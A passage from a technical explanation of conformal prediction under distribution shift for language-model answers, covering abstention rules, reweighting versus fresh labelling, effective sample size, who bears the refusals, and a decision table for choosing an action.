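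The old threshold can be too high or too low once the team abstains on some prompts. In the original two-topic sample, the weighted threshold of 0.87 is higher than necessary if the team refuses medical prompts. If the team instead answers only medical prompts and sends general ones to another system, a threshold of 0.87 gives 83% coverage, and it has to rise to 0.92 to reach 90%.

The refusal rule can use the model's response as well as the prompt. A team could choose an entropy limit in advance, discard calibration questions above it, and reweight the others. SConU filters only the new questions and keeps every calibration question, so the remaining new questions differ from the calibration questions even without a shift. Zhou and Cheng recompute the answer threshold using only the calibration questions their system would answer.

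A fixed limit on the ratio works in the same way. For the earlier narrow topic with a ratio of 500, clipping at 20 could reduce coverage by up to 4.8 percentage points. Refusing every prompt with a ratio above 20 instead leaves 5% of users without an answer but adds no bias for the others. Removing calibration prompts also lowers the total weight, so the team should check the test-point mass again afterwards.

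### Labelling new prompts

Instead of abstaining, a team can obtain correct answers for a random sample of recent deployment prompts and calibrate on those without weights. Because the sample already has the deployment mix, this method requires no density ratio or embedding. It also doesn't assume that the scores for a given prompt have stayed the same, so it corrects for a new model version or a stricter fact-checker too. The ordinary conformal guarantee applies as long as the traffic and the system don't change after the team draws the sample.

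Fresh labels give a more stable threshold than reweighting once a team can afford more than n_eff of them. The original two-topic sample has an n_eff of 500, so reweighting it is sensible for a team that can label only 100 prompts. The sample with 990 general and 10 medical prompts has an n_eff of 28. For that sample, 100 fresh labels would reduce the standard deviation of coverage to about 3 points, from the 5.7 points estimated from n_eff.

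This rule overstates the value of the old prompts when the shift is towards harder ones. Under the variance formula that accounts for where the misses fall, the first sample is equivalent to about 350 fresh labels and the second to about 17. Errors in the estimated ratio reduce the value of the old prompts further.

Labelling prompts on the scarce topic can make coverage less variable than labelling the same number of random ones. If the team adds 50 labelled medical prompts to the sample of 990 general and 10 medical ones and weights by topic, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about 2.9 points. It would be 4.2 points if the team calibrated on 50 random deployment prompts alone. But the targeted approach still relies on the old scores for general prompts, so it doesn't help if those scores have changed.

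Labelling a few more prompts can also end a refusal. In the sample with one medical prompt, five more labelled medical prompts would make the medical threshold finite. Coverage would then average about 91%, but with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the team should keep labelling. A sensible order is to refuse first and then label the refused prompts.

The team can use a labelled audit as the fresh calibration sample, since it has already paid for the labels. The team then needs other labelled prompts to test the new threshold, because coverage measured on the prompts that set the threshold would be close to the target by construction.

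### Who gets no answer

Refusals based on overlap affect people whose prompts are rare in the calibration sample, while refusals based on entropy affect people whose questions are hard for the model. In the sample with one medical prompt, refusing based on overlap means that general users get answers and medical users get none. If the calibration prompts came from an English benchmark, these refusals would mostly affect people who write in other languages, even when their questions are easy.

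A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for some users. If law questions make up 5% of traffic and the system refuses them all and answers everything else, the overall rate is only 5%, even though nobody with a legal question gets an answer. A team should therefore report refusal rates by topic and language next to the coverage on answered prompts. Otherwise the team could improve its coverage figures by refusing the users its system serves worst.

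Laghuvarapu and colleagues suggest that medical models could refer unusual patients to clinicians and keep a guarantee for well-represented groups. Referral is safer than a confident wrong answer, but it works only if the clinicians have time. If a service receives 1,000 prompts a day and refuses the 600 that are medical, it sends clinicians 600 cases a day. If they can handle 100, the other 500 patients wait or go without care.

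When experts answer the refused prompts, their answers can become calibration labels for the missing topic. These labels cover only refused prompts, so the team should use them with topic weights rather than treat them as a random sample of traffic. If nobody collects these labels, the same users will keep getting refusals.

### Choosing an action

The table combines these checks, and the first row that fits applies. L is the number of random deployment prompts the team can label. How large n_eff must be depends on how much variation in coverage the team accepts. At a 90% target, an n_eff of 100 gives coverage a standard deviation of about 3 points.

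| Overlap | n_eff | Test-point mass | Audit result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | Coverage low, more misses within topics | Calibrate on fresh labels without weights, and refuse the affected topics until then |
| Any | Any | Any | Coverage low, same misses within topics | Estimate the ratio again and repeat the checks |
| A topic has no calibration prompts | Any | 100% with the true ratio, but possibly small with an estimated one | On target | Refuse the topic, recompute the threshold for the rest, and label prompts on the topic |
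| Every topic present | Below L | Any | On target | Calibrate on L fresh labels without weights |
| Every topic present | Above L but inadequate | Any | On target | Refuse the prompts with the largest ratios and recompute the threshold |
| Every topic present | Above L and adequate | Above α for some prompts | On target | Refuse those prompts and recompute the threshold |
| Every topic present | Above L and adequate | At most α for every prompt | On target | Answer with the weighted threshold |
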